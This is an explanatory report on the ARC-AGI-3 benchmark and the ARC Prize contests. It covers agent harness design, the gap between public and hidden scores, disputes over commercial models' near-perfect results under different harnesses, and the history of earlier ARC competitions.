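Banwait's first text format needed 3,500 tokens per frame, so a game of 200 actions would produce 700,000 tokens, probably too many for a conversation on a single graphics card. At 370 tokens per frame, the total is 74,000, which is much more manageable. A searchable record avoids the problem because the frames are stored in ordinary files and only the search results enter the conversation.

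Deleting old messages also slows an agent down. A language model can reuse its stored record of the game only up to the first point where the text has changed, so after the oldest message is removed, the card has to process almost everything that followed it again. Sarbloh avoids such deletions, and 98.4% of its lookups found stored results it could reuse. An agent that has to delete messages can save time by occasionally removing a large batch instead of one message every turn.

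*Harness as a Language* (2026), which describes a general framework for agents, includes detailed instructions for searching the record left by a previous agent. The model should use distinctive search terms, because broad ones return too much. It should write only the search in that step and wait for the result, so that it doesn't act on what it expects to find. The search should also skip the output of earlier searches, which contains the same words and clutters the results. A small model may need such instructions even more than a large one.

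A record of frames and moves still leaves out why the model made each move. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that keeping GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning between moves and compressing the history when it grew long together tripled the model's score. With both changes, GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels of the game cd82, where no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first. OpenAI changed both settings at once, so the result does not show how much the saved reasoning contributed. But saving the model's conclusions alongside the frames adds little overhead, and an entrant building a searchable record has little reason to leave them out.

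### Failures to look for

A low score does not reveal what went wrong, so an entrant needs to read the agent's logs. These problems affected the documented entries or shaped their design:

| Problem | Typical sign in the logs | Possible remedy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wasted clicks | Repeated clicks on similar objects, with no change in the frame | Block that type of object for a while | ARC Prize |
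| Unusable replies | Broken JSON, or actions the game does not offer | Repair the reply and check it before sending a move | ARC Prize |
| Full context window | The agent repeats old experiments, or each turn takes longer | Save discoveries outside the conversation | ARC Prize |
| Harmful tools | Results improve when a tool is off | Give every tool a switch | ARC Prize |
| Aimless restarts | Many resets and no completed level | Require a new plan before each reset | Banwait |
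| Misread displays | Plans that ignore a move counter or treat decoration as a target | Test each guess with one move | Banwait |
| Missed distant effects | Notes that a move "did nothing" when something changed across the board | Show the whole frame, not only the changed cells | Banwait |

The hardest failure to spot is a local score that does not predict the hidden one. Murad noticed this with forge, and Sarbloh's drop from 63.5% to 16.53% is a much larger example. The logs look normal because the agent plays the public games well. An entrant finds out only when a change that improved the local score leaves the leaderboard score unchanged.

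Setting some public games aside for testing helps a little. Onoda and colleagues tested their network only on games it had not trained on, and trained on all 25 only for the version they submitted. Their score still more than halved on the leaderboard, a smaller relative drop than Sarbloh's, although luck strongly affects scores that low. The developer also has to avoid learning from the reserved games, because fixing problems seen in them starts to tune the agent to those games too. Even a careful test uses the easier public games, so it is better for choosing between two versions of an agent than for predicting a leaderboard score.

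## Judging claims that an AI has already matched humans

Months before Tufa Labs won the contest with 72.56%, companies outside it reported scores of 99% and 100% on ARC-AGI-3. Some of those scores came from the public games and others from the hidden ones. The software around a model also affected its score, in one case by more than 30 points.

### Eight months of test results

The Foundation's own tests on the semi-private set show most clearly how commercial models improved. Its technical paper, *ARC-AGI-3*, lists four models from March, all below 1%. The top score then rose to 1.5%, according to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, and ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported 30.16% for that model on 24 July.

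In September, ARC Prize began publishing two scores for a model. The Standard harness lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and summarises long histories. The last three rows of the table come from Faisal, and a dash means these sources give no score.

| Model | Result published | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
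|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.20 (xAI) | March | 0.10% | – |
| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | March | 0.20% | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | March | 0.40% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | March | 0.50% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Between March and July | 1.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.16% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |
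| Gemini 4 Argon | By December | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | By December | 81.2% | – |

The November date comes from TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026), which called GPT-6.2 Astra the first model to reach 100%.

The first rows are not strictly comparable with the later ones because ARC Prize changed the prompt. In March, it told the model that its whole reply would carry over to the next turn. Around the time of the Opus 4.8 test, it rewrote the prompt to explicitly invite notes. The change may have helped later models a little, but scores kept climbing long after it.

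Which model is ahead also depends on the column. Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the Standard harness by almost 11 points, while GPT-6.2 Astra has the only perfect score with the Provider Adapter.

### Fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels

ARC Prize reported that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median tested human on 96% of levels. If that figure covers every level in the set, it must come from a run with the Provider Adapter. A model that beat the median on 96% of all levels would score above 90%, even if it failed the rest, but Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness.

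The 96% is a share of levels, not people, and the median for each level includes only the testers who finished it. OpenAI estimated from the official gameplay logs that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public set.

The average human score on the harder hidden games is unlikely to be higher, so GPT-6 Astra probably played better than a typical untrained person even on the Standard harness. GPT-5.6 Sol probably did not in the Foundation's own setup, where it scored only 13.3% even on the public games. The dispute over test setups is mostly about the stricter target of 100%.

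ARC Prize also said that Astra turned each unfamiliar game into a compact set of logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking the board and planning moves. A made-up example of such a note for the game ls20 is "plus → key turns 90°; box opens if key = box". A model that writes notes like this loses less information when the software discards everything else.

### Why one model gets two scores

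A language model has no memory between requests, so before each move the harness has to send it all the information it will use. Suppose a model playing ls20 works out that the plus sign turns the key by a quarter and that the key needs two more turns. The Standard harness then discards this hidden reasoning. If the model's reply contained only the move "up", the next request includes the earlier frames and moves but not the conclusion, and the model has to work it out again. With the Provider Adapter, the model continues from where it stopped.

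#### OpenAI's July experiment

OpenAI found this problem when it looked into GPT-5.6 Sol's low score. The model had solved a long-standing problem in mathematics and beaten the game Pokémon FireRed, so 7.8% on a set of small puzzle games was puzzling. In the logs, the model dwelt on every move and made little progress. OpenAI blamed two features of the official harness:

- **Discarded reasoning:** After each action, the model could see its past moves and brief notes, but not the thinking behind them.
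- **Truncation:** Once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness deleted the oldest messages.

Under the second limit, the conversation can hold at most about 42 full frames, because each has 4,096 cells and each cell takes at least one character. People need about 50 actions for level 6 of vc33, so even a model that played as efficiently would have the level's first frames drop out of its conversation before it finished.

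OpenAI then ran the public games through its Responses API, the interface outside programs use to access its models. OpenAI kept the model's reasoning from one move to the next and replaced truncation with compaction, which gives the model a summary of the older part of the conversation. It kept the size limit almost the same, at 175,000 tokens, because the grids take up about one token per character in its models.

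GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. It also wrote about a sixth as many tokens, which makes sense because it no longer had to interpret the game from scratch before each move.

OpenAI argued that a benchmark always measures a model together with choices about settings, prompts and surrounding software that readers seldom see. OpenAI trains its models to work with access to their earlier reasoning, which ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding product Codex both preserve. By this argument, the official harness tested the model under conditions its users rarely encounter.

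OpenAI has an obvious interest in a higher score, but the comparison with people supports its case. The participants in San Francisco remembered their thinking from one move to the next. Someone who forgot it after every move and had only brief notes would surely have needed more actions.

The Standard harness is still a useful measure of how well a model decides what is worth writing down. Claude Fable 5.2's score of 81.2% suggests that a strong model can make up for much of the lost memory by choosing its notes well.

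#### A comparison that mixed two sets

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared Sol's 38.3% with 30.2% for Opus 5 and with Sol's official 7.8%, but the 38.3% came from the public games and the other two scores from the hidden ones. Sol's baseline on the public games is 13.3%, so its score improved about threefold rather than fivefold.

Sol's two official scores also give a rough idea of how much harder the hidden games are. With the same model and harness, the score was about 40% lower on the hidden games, falling from 13.3% to 7.8%. If Sol's score with the improved setup fell by the same proportion, it would be about 22%, well below Opus 5's. One model's drop is a weak basis for a forecast, but it is enough to make the headline doubtful.

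#### Astra at different levels of reasoning

OpenAI's models have a setting for how much they reason before they reply. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra at several levels with both harnesses:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 | 35.9 points |
| Xhigh | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 | 39.1 points |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 | 45.1 points |
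| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 | 59.8 points |

The headline scores of 62.7% and 99.9% come from different rows because each is the best in its column. At equal effort, the gap ranges from 36 to 60 points. Unusually, more reasoning also made the runs cheaper, because Astra needed fewer actions and each action required a paid request.

With the Provider Adapter, the amount of reasoning hardly affected the score. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Astra scored 96.7% with the reasoning effort set to "none". If that setting turns hidden reasoning off, there was little of it to preserve, so most of the gain must have come from something else. The likely source is the fuller history that compaction leaves in view.

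Constantin also reports that on the 167 combinations of game and reasoning level that Astra solved with both harnesses, the runs with the Provider Adapter used 49% fewer tokens and were about 3.66 times faster.

The title of Constantin's article overstates the case. GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same help in OpenAI's July experiment and scored only 38.3% on easier games. On the Standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%. The newer model therefore accounts for a large part of the 99.9%.

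Constantin is right that the most widely shared comparison, 99.9% for Astra against 7.8% for Sol, credits the model with an improvement that came partly from the harness. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, says the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score", but that sentence omits the Standard result of 62.7%.

### The case against harnesses made for the test

In its technical paper, the Foundation said that its official leaderboard would use no harness. Models would still need software to show them the frames, but it would be minimal and the same for every model, with one short prompt and no added tools. The Foundation wanted to test how systems handle a problem that nobody has prepared them for, much as it had tested people who came in without preparation.

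The ARC Prize Foundation was worried about two kinds of preparation. A developer can build an agent with knowledge of particular public games and then test it on those same games. A developer can also prepare an agent for ARC-AGI-3 games in general, by training it on thousands of imitations or by writing strategies for such games into the harness. The second kind can raise scores even on hidden games, and the Foundation objects that the score then reflects how clever the harness's human designers were.

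#### What the Opus 4.6 results show

The Foundation tested this worry by hiring researchers to build general harnesses around three public games, ls20, ft09 and vc33. It then tried the harnesses on the full public set, which the researchers had not seen at the time. The results varied sharply between games. Claude Opus 4.6 with the Duke University harness scored 97.1% on a version of tr87 but 0.0% on bp35.

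The Foundation's first conclusion from this was that models could read the frames and send moves well, so the test's format was not holding them back. The tr87 result strongly supports this.

The evidence is mixed for the second conclusion, that success on games a designer has seen does not carry over to new ones. Neither tr87 nor bp35 was among the three games the researchers worked with, so the harness succeeded on one unfamiliar game and failed on the other. That makes a harness an unreliable guide to general ability, but it does not show that harnesses fail to generalise.

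#### Where the line is now

The line between a general harness and a special one was hard to draw from the start. The software company Symbolica released a harness called Arcgentica, in which one part of the system plans and delegates while others do the work and return short summaries. In *Day 1 of ARC-AGI-3*, a discussion on the forum Hacker News, one commenter objected that the score came from the public games, and another asked how Opus would do with the same harness. Both points were good, but returning summaries to keep the conversation from overflowing is a general technique, and compaction serves the same purpose.

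After OpenAI published its July experiment, Chollet changed which test setups he would accept. In a statement quoted by The Decoder, he still ruled out harnesses "custom-made to solve the benchmark" or containing knowledge of its format. But he accepted general settings that a company had not developed for ARC-AGI-3 and that all its customers could use. He conceded that using different settings for different companies created "a potential parity issue", which he could accept if the testers reported the settings and the cost.

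Five weeks later ARC Prize published both of Astra's scores. This was a clear change from giving every model the same plain setup, although the Foundation had always allowed for tools that a company ran out of sight on its own servers. Publishing both scores is better than choosing one, because the difference between them shows how much a model depends on having its reasoning preserved.

The Provider Adapter column also has weaknesses. The preserved reasoning is "opaque", according to ARC Prize, so outsiders cannot check what a model carries from one move to the next. Each company's interface also preserves and summarises reasoning differently, so the 2.5-point gap between Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6.2 Astra may be due as much to the interfaces as to the models.

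### Near-perfect scores on the public games

Developers outside the Foundation cannot test on the hidden sets, so they use the 25 public games. Several reported near-perfect scores in the summer of 2026 or soon after.

#### Schema

A pseudonymous forum user, westurner, quoted the announcement of a harness called Schema. Schema's developers reported 99% on the public set with Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, and 95.35% with GPT-5.6 Sol. They compared its approach to a choice physicists faced when experiments failed to detect the aether, the medium light was supposed to travel through. Lorentz kept the aether and adjusted the rules, while Einstein dropped it from his description of the world. The analogy suggests that Schema has a model revise both its account of a game's rules and its list of what the game contains.

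Three models scored above 95% with Schema, so the harness's success does not depend on the quirks of a single model. GPT-5.6 Sol's result is the most informative because it can be compared with the model's other scores on the same games. The model reached 13.3% with the official harness, 38.3% with preserved reasoning and compaction, and 95.35% with Schema. It was evidently far more capable of solving these games than its official score indicated.

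The result doesn't show how Schema would do on unfamiliar games. Strands Agents classes Schema as a specialised harness, the kind the Foundation distrusts. Schema is also expensive to run. Strands Agents cites research on a harness that kept the history in an external log and retrieved only the relevant parts. That harness scored similarly to Schema and another specialised harness but used 4.2 to 5.8 times fewer billed tokens.

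#### NVIDIA AVO

NVIDIA (2026) reported that its agent AVO (Agentic Variation Operators), using Claude Opus 5, scored 100%. The agent completed all 183 levels of 25 environments, which are the totals for the public set. It used 12% fewer actions than VISTA, another agent tested on those environments.

AVO is a coding agent that NVIDIA first used to speed up programs for its own graphics cards. In that work, it explored more than 500 directions and kept 40 versions of the code. The main agent inspects the situation, plans, makes a change and tests the result, and it keeps a memory throughout the task. A separate supervisor component monitors overall progress and steps in when it stalls. For ARC-AGI-3, NVIDIA says it changed only the tools that connect the agent to the task and the measure of success.

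An agent designed for programming work also finished every public level, at or near the human baseline's efficiency. This is better evidence of general ability than a score from software written for the games. The tools connecting the agent to the games could still contain some knowledge of ARC-AGI-3, and NVIDIA's engineers could study the games while building those tools.

NVIDIA says in its subtitle that AVO took Claude Opus 5 "from a 30% model baseline to 100%". The 30% appears to be the Foundation's 30.16% score on the hidden games. If so, the 70-point gain reflects both a better harness and an easier set of games, and nobody can tell from these two numbers how much each contributed.

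#### A manual for every game

*100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set* (Bedi, 2026) shows how much it helps to know a game in advance. An agent powered by GPT-5.6 scored 100% and wrote manuals for the games. Gemini 3.7 Flash then scored 96.42% by learning from the manuals.

Bedi compares that score with a "human baseline of 95.4", which cannot be the same measure as the 48% that OpenAI estimated for the average tester. To judge a claim that an agent "beats the human baseline", a reader needs to know which people the baseline describes.

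Bedi presents the manuals openly, as an experiment in agents learning from one another. A model could also get similar help unintentionally, through its training data. The public games have been online since March 2026, so the training data of later models may include discussions, solutions or whole recorded games. Such a model would start with some of the information in a manual already stored in its parameters.

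### Verified scores, and what they cost

ARC Prize publishes its testing policy so that anyone can check its methods. It treats a score as verified only if the score comes from a hidden test set and the Foundation's official process, which an academic panel checks. If a model's results are incomplete, ARC Prize marks the missing tasks as wrong. It labels some early results "preview" to show that they are unofficial.

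Other results can go on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, which accepts general-purpose, reproducible systems. Developers report their own ARC-AGI-3 scores, and the Foundation checks them only in exceptional cases.

"Verified" can also mean something weaker. Bedi says an official ARC scorecard verified the 100% result, but a scorecard records the moves a program sent and the score they earned. The Foundation's program that replays human moves would be verified in the same way.

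Even when a score is verified, outsiders cannot see which hidden games a model failed or whether two models failed the same ones. According to a Stanford data page also titled *ARC-AGI-3*, the Foundation publishes game-by-game results only for the public set and gives a single total for each hidden set.

Cost limits which systems can be tested and how often. ARC Prize had a testing limit of $10,000 per model. Testing Claude Opus 4.8 on the 55 semi-private games exceeded that limit, and ARC Prize announced a fixed maximum cost per game for later tests. The leaderboard still has a note that it shows only systems costing less than $10,000 to run, but each of the eight Astra runs in the table above cost more. Together they cost about $226,000, close to the $225,000 in awards that ARC Prize calls guaranteed on its prize pages.

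### Six questions to ask about a score

A reader who meets a new claim can check it in this order, since the first questions settle the most.

1. **Which games did the system play?** A result on 25 environments or 183 levels comes from the public set. A result on 55 environments comes from one of the hidden sets.
2. **Which harness did it use?** Compare a score only with others from the same setup. If an announcement gives one number for a commercial model, look for the other on the Foundation's leaderboard.
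3. **Who ran the test?** Only the Foundation can run a commercial model on the hidden games. A scorecard for the public games confirms the moves but not how the agent came to choose them.
4. **What did it cost?** RHAE counts only actions, so an agent can buy a better score with more computation between moves. Divide the total by the number of environments to compare it with other runs.
5. **Had the system seen similar games?** Check whether the developers had access to the games, whether the agent carried notes from one run to another, and whether the model came out after the games did. Nobody outside the company can check a commercial model's training data.
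6. **Does the entry meet the prize rules?** This matters only for the $700,000. A result can be impressive and still be ineligible.

Here are the answers for three of the results:

| Question | GPT-6 Astra, 99.9% | NVIDIA AVO, 100% | GPT-5.6 Sol, 38.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games | 55 semi-private | 25 public | 25 public |
| Harness | Provider Adapter | NVIDIA's own agent | OpenAI's own setup, with general settings |
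| Tester | The Foundation | NVIDIA | OpenAI |
| Cost | $18,817, or $342 per game | Reported in actions, 12% fewer than VISTA | Reported in tokens, a sixth of the official harness's output |
| Similar games | Hidden games, unknown training data | Games open to the developers | Games open to the developers |
| Prize rules | Not met | Not met | Not met |

Astra's result is strong evidence that a commercial model can learn unfamiliar games of this kind in about as few actions as a competent first-time player, when the model keeps its reasoning between moves, as people do. But each game cost $342, roughly 20 times what the Foundation paid a participant to play one.

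The games also may not have been entirely new to the models. Each test sends the semi-private games to the company's servers, and by September OpenAI's servers had already received them during tests of several earlier models. There is no evidence that OpenAI trained on them. A score on the fully private set would remove this doubt, but none of the commercial results above comes from that set.

Even a perfect score would not make Astra an artificial general intelligence (AGI) by the Foundation's definition, which covers any skill a human can acquire. Constantin notes that the Foundation is not claiming AGI.

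AVO's 100% score supports the narrower claim that, with the right agent around it, Claude Opus 5 can finish every public game at about human efficiency. Whether it could do so the first time it sees a game is unknown. The Foundation could find out by running AVO on the semi-private set.

OpenAI's finding that a change in settings tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score is believable, because OpenAI compared the same model on the same games. But the higher score, 38.3%, is below OpenAI's own estimate for the average human tester, and it does not show that Sol was better than Claude Opus 5.

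### Why none of these scores won the $700,000

GPT-6 Astra fell 0.1% short of the required score over 55 games. That equals about 5.5% of a single game, which one slow level could account for. GPT-6.2 Astra then closed the gap. But ARC Prize reserves the Grand Prize for the first eligible agent to reach 100%, and a commercial model is ineligible for several reasons.

Entries can't use the internet on Kaggle's machines, which rules out any model that runs on a company's servers. The 100% score also came from the semi-private games, while the prize apparently depends on the fully private ones.

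The open-source condition would exclude these systems even without the ban. NVIDIA could publish all of AVO's code, but the agent needs Claude Opus 5, which only Anthropic could release. The same applies to Schema with any of the three models its developers named.

This was already the case in 2025, when ARC Prize said that the lack of internet access meant "no API-based systems like GPT/o3/Claude/etc". It offered those systems a separate leaderboard with no prize money.

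## How the 2026 rules grew out of earlier ARC competitions

ARC Prize has kept commercial models out of its main annual contests since 2024, and several other 2026 rules also predate ARC-AGI-3. The table compares the main contests, with dashes marking missing details.

| Contest | Test | Prizes | Target | Computer | Teams | Winning score | Winning method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaggle 2020 | ARC-AGI-1 | $20,000 | – | – | 913 | About 20% | Program search |
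| ARCathon 2022 | ARC-AGI-1 | $100,000 | – | – | 118 | – | Program search |
| ARCathon 2023 | ARC-AGI-1 | $100,000 | – | Probably one P100 for 2 hours | Over 265 | 30% | Program search, early test-time training |
| ARC Prize 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | Over $1M | 85% | One P100 for 12 hours | 1,430 | 53.5% | Test-time training |
| ARC Prize 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | $1M | 85% | Four L4s | 1,455 | 24.03% | Synthetic puzzles, test-time training |
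| ARC Prize 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 | $700,000 | 85% | Four L4s for 12 hours | 8,466 in both contests | 91.25% | – |
| ARC Prize 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | $850,000 | 100% | One RTX PRO 6000 for 9 hours | 8,466 in both contests | 72.56% | – |

The scores do not form a single trend, because the test changed twice. The score fell from 53.5% to 24.03% in 2025, when the puzzles became much harder.

### Small contests, 2020 to 2023

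Chollet held the first contest on Kaggle in 2020 to test his belief that existing methods could not easily solve his puzzles. The winner, who competed as "icecuber", solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles according to ARC Prize, or 20.6% according to *What is ARC?*, a guide to the puzzles.

The winning program used a library of hand-written grid operations, such as rotating a shape or changing a colour, and did not learn anything. It tried chains of these operations until one turned every example input into its matching output, then applied that chain to the new grid. This works for simple rules but soon becomes impractical as the chains get longer, because 100 operations can form 10,000 chains of two and 100 million chains of four.

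*ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) reports that no deep-learning entry scored above 1% in the 2020 contest. Together, though, the entries solved 49% of the hidden puzzles, nearly all by brute-force search, and ARC Prize later concluded that many of the puzzles revealed little about general intelligence.

Lab42, a Swiss non-profit for AI research, then ran two "ARCathons" with Chollet. Michael Hodel won the first, in 2022, and later wrote one of the strongest libraries of operations for this kind of search. In 2023, Team SM (Somayyeh Gholami and Mehran Kazeminia) and MindsAI shared first place with 30%. Chollet and colleagues, however, give 33% for MindsAI at the end of that contest.

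Earlier ARC competitions set tight computing limits. *Don't throw the baby out with the bathwater* (2025), by Jack Cole and Mohamed Osman of MindsAI, describes a limit of two hours on a single P100 graphics card. The 2024 contest allowed twelve hours on the same card, so the two-hour limit probably dates from the ARCathon period.

Chollet and colleagues treat the slow rise from 20% to 33% over these years as a sign that progress towards AGI had stalled. The contests were a weak test of that, because they offered little money and the ARCathons attracted only a few hundred teams. When the 2024 contest offered more than $1 million, the best score rose by over 20 points in five months, although better open-weight models surely helped too.

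### ARC Prize 2024 and test-time training

Knoop and Chollet launched ARC Prize in June 2024 and at first paid for it themselves. They offered a Grand Prize of $600,000 for 85% on the hidden puzzles of ARC-AGI-1. That target was below the 97% and 98% scored by the two people who had tested those puzzles. Entries ran offline and could use about $10 worth of computing.

The ARChitects won with 53.5%. Their entry relied on test-time training, in which a model keeps learning while it takes the test. For each puzzle, the method works roughly like this:

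1. Take the puzzle's example pairs, usually about three.
2. Make many variants of them, for instance by rotating the grids or swapping colours.
3. Train the model briefly on these variants, which produces a temporary version of it for this one puzzle.
4. Let that version predict the answer for several variants of the new grid.
5. Submit the answers that stay most consistent across the variants.

MindsAI had introduced the technique to these contests in 2023. The evidence that it helped is strong. Chollet and colleagues report that no model that predicted answers directly scored above 11% without this extra training. They also found that models predicting answers and models writing programs tended to solve different puzzles, so combining the two helped.

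Alongside the contest, ARC Prize ran a second leaderboard for systems that used the internet. These systems could spend up to $10,000 on commercial models, about 1,000 times the Kaggle budget, but the leaderboard offered no prize money. Jeremy Berman's system had the top score, 53.6%, almost the same as the ARChitects. Chollet and colleagues took the similar scores as a sign that beating the test might not require massive computing power.

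### How o3 passed 85% without winning

Within weeks, OpenAI showed that more computing power could raise scores. On 20 December 2024, ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reported that a preview of the model o3 scored 75.7% on 100 semi-private puzzles when it made six attempts per puzzle, and 87.5% when it made 1,024.

The second result passed the 85% mark, but the run cost $456,000 by ARC Prize's later estimate, about 45,600 times the computing budget of a Kaggle entry. The cheaper run still cost $2,680 and missed the target. The model was also closed, and the o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different version from the one ARC Prize had tested. OpenAI had trained the tested version on 75% of the public training puzzles, which contestants were also free to do.

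ARC Prize called o3 a breakthrough but did not award the Grand Prize. It promised to keep running the competition until someone produced an efficient, open-source solution that scored 85%. When GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 in November 2026, ARC Prize again reserved the prize for open entries that ran within the contest's limits.

Cost was a stronger objection to o3 than to its successors. o3's 87.5% run cost $4,560 per puzzle, about 900 times the roughly $5 that ARC Prize paid a person to solve one. GPT-6 Astra's best run on ARC-AGI-3 cost about 20 times as much as a human player. The case for withholding the prize from commercial models now depends much more on openness and on keeping the games secret.

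### ARC Prize 2025

By the end of 2024, ARC-AGI-1 was becoming less useful as a benchmark. Teams had submitted roughly 10,000 entries against the same 100 hidden puzzles, so some had probably tuned their programs to those puzzles unintentionally. Combining many low-compute Kaggle entries could already reach 81%. The different sets of puzzles also seemed to vary in difficulty, which made scores hard to compare.

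ARC-AGI-2 kept the format but made the puzzles harder. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, people took about 300 seconds on average to solve one, compared with 30 seconds for the first version. The Foundation tested them on more than 400 untrained people to make sure the puzzles were solvable.

The 2026 contest kept several rules from 2025, including the use of separate hidden sets for the live ranking and the final scores. The year after MindsAI kept its method private, ARC Prize also began requiring teams to publish their methods before it revealed final scores.

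The Grand Prize rose to $700,000, still for a score of 85%, but with a new cost limit of about $2.50 per puzzle. That limit could hardly have mattered, because ARC Prize valued the computing in a full Kaggle run at about $50, or about $0.21 for each of the 240 hidden puzzles. The winning entry's reported cost of $0.20 per puzzle therefore probably reflects the contest's hardware limit more than unusual efficiency.

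NVARC, a team from Nvidia, won with 24.03%. It generated many artificial puzzles, trained a 4-billion-parameter model on them and then used test-time training on each hidden puzzle. ARC Prize says NVARC built on the ARChitects' published 2024 entry. The ARChitects came second with 16.53%, using a new system. If NVARC's lead depended on the older code, publishing that code cost the ARChitects $15,000, the difference between the first two prizes. The organisers intended the open-source rule to allow this kind of reuse.

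NVARC's final system also used parts based on the Tiny Recursive Model, which won Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau the $50,000 first prize for papers. This network has only 7 million parameters. It guesses an answer and then revises it up to 16 times. On its own, it scored 8% on ARC-AGI-2, more than the fourth-placed entry's 6.67%, though not necessarily on the same puzzles.

### The ARC-AGI-3 preview of summer 2025

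While that contest was under way, ARC Prize tried out its new format in a much smaller one. It released three public games, ls20, ft09 and vc33, and held back three others to test the agents. Developers could submit agents from 18 July to 10 August. The AI company Hugging Face sponsored the contest, which had a prize pool of $7,500, including $5,000 for first place.

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview Agent Competition* (2025) set two computing limits. An agent that called commercial models had to reproduce its results for less than $1,000 within eight hours. An agent that ran on its own had eight hours on one RTX 5090, a high-end consumer graphics card. ARC Prize could let agents send the hidden games to outside companies because it planned to publish those games afterwards.

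Twelve teams entered, and ARC Prize tested eight agents on the hidden games. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) lists these seven:

| Agent | Approach | Score | Levels completed | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StochasticGoose | Neural network that guides random play | 12.58% | 18 | 255,964 |
| Blind Squirrel | Map of visited states, with a learned ranking of moves | 6.71% | 13 | 109,108 |
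| Explore It Till You Solve It | Map of visited frames | 3.64% | 12 | 278,158 |
| GuidedRandomAgent | Random play with hand-written rules | 2.24% | 11 | 39,881 |
| Fluxonian | Language model with a library of operations | 8.04% | 5 | 11,890 |
| Play Zero Agent | Random play and a language model that watches video | 4.37% | 5 | 7,226 |
| Tomas Engine | Language model that often crashed | 3.70% | 1 | 79 |

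#### How StochasticGoose played

Dries Smit's winning agent used a small neural network only to predict which actions would change a given frame. The agent started out acting almost at random, recorded whether each action had any effect, and trained the network on the results as it went. It then favoured the actions that the network predicted would have an effect.

In vc33, a game controlled by clicks, the agent's first clicks, nearly 350 of them, had no effect. It then learned which parts of the screen responded and clicked mostly there. This made random play much less wasteful, since most of the 4,096 cells in a click-based game do nothing. But the agent had no representation of a goal, so it completed levels by chance, using about 14,000 actions for each one.

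Blind Squirrel's search was a little more directed. It mapped the states it had visited and dropped actions that led in circles or changed nothing. Whenever it completed a level, it worked backwards to label the earlier states with their distance from the end, then trained a small network to prefer moves that reduced that distance.

#### What counted as a better result

The table shows how much the choice of measure mattered. Tomas Engine completed one level in 79 actions and scored slightly more than an agent that completed twelve levels in 278,158. The language models completed few levels but wasted far fewer actions.

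Fluxonian also had a higher score than Blind Squirrel but did not take second place. ARC Prize seems to have ranked the agents by how many levels they completed. This matches the contest's stated objective, but the rules also said that scores on the hidden games would decide the ranking. After the contest, ARC Prize decided to use "score" only for performance relative to humans and to report completed levels separately.

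The winning score of 12.58% is not comparable with any 2026 score. ARC Prize calculated it from preliminary human results, before it started squaring each level's efficiency. Squaring would greatly lower the score of an agent like StochasticGoose.

#### What the organisers changed

The main lesson was that random search could beat some of the preview games. For the full test, the designers therefore rejected levels that a random player would win more than once in 10,000 attempts, with exceptions for the tutorial levels. They also gave efficiency more weight because it was the clearest difference between people and the winning agents.

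Many of the other changes were practical:

- Players wanted a way to take back a move, so ARC Prize added an undo action to some games.
- Developers had been unsure which moves a game allowed, so the games now list them.
- Many teams asked to play offline, because training an agent over the internet was too slow. The 2026 starter kit lets them do this.
- Some recordings of brute-force play had grown to tens of gigabytes, so ARC Prize planned limits that would stop such runs early.

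The preview also gave ARC Prize some confidence that people would enjoy the format. More than 1,200 people played over 3,900 games in the first month, and most of them won. These players chose to visit the website, so they were probably more interested in puzzles than the general public. Completion rates were much lower in the later San Francisco study.

### What stayed the same and what changed in 2026

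By 2026, four principles were well established: hidden tests, offline runs, published solutions and a Grand Prize that carried over if nobody won it. The Foundation strengthened the first by hiding a larger share of the material. ARC-AGI-2 had roughly ten public puzzles for every private one. ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games and 110 hidden ones, so developers have much less to train on.

#### Games instead of puzzles

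The switch to games was the first major format change since 2019. New static puzzles would have been open to the same overfitting that the Foundation suspected on the older ones.

Games without instructions also test whether a player can decide what to find out and what to aim for. Static puzzles can't test this because they give the solver all the information and a clear task at the start. Since a game is played step by step, the Foundation can also measure how much experience the player needs and compare that with a person's, whereas a puzzle only lets it compare whether their answers are right.

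Developers can train on imitation games too, but a game takes more work to build than a grid puzzle.

#### From 85% to 100%

The old 85% target was the share of puzzles that a program got right, while the new 100% target refers to the human baseline, so the two numbers can't be compared directly.

In practice, an 85% target would mostly have allowed more failures. An agent could have failed eight of the 55 games completely and still won by playing the other 47 perfectly, whereas the 100% target requires it to finish every level. The lower target would have helped less if the agent finished everything, because it would have allowed only about 8% more actions than the baseline.

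The change made no difference to the outcome in 2026. Tufa Labs' 72.56% would have missed an 85% target as well.

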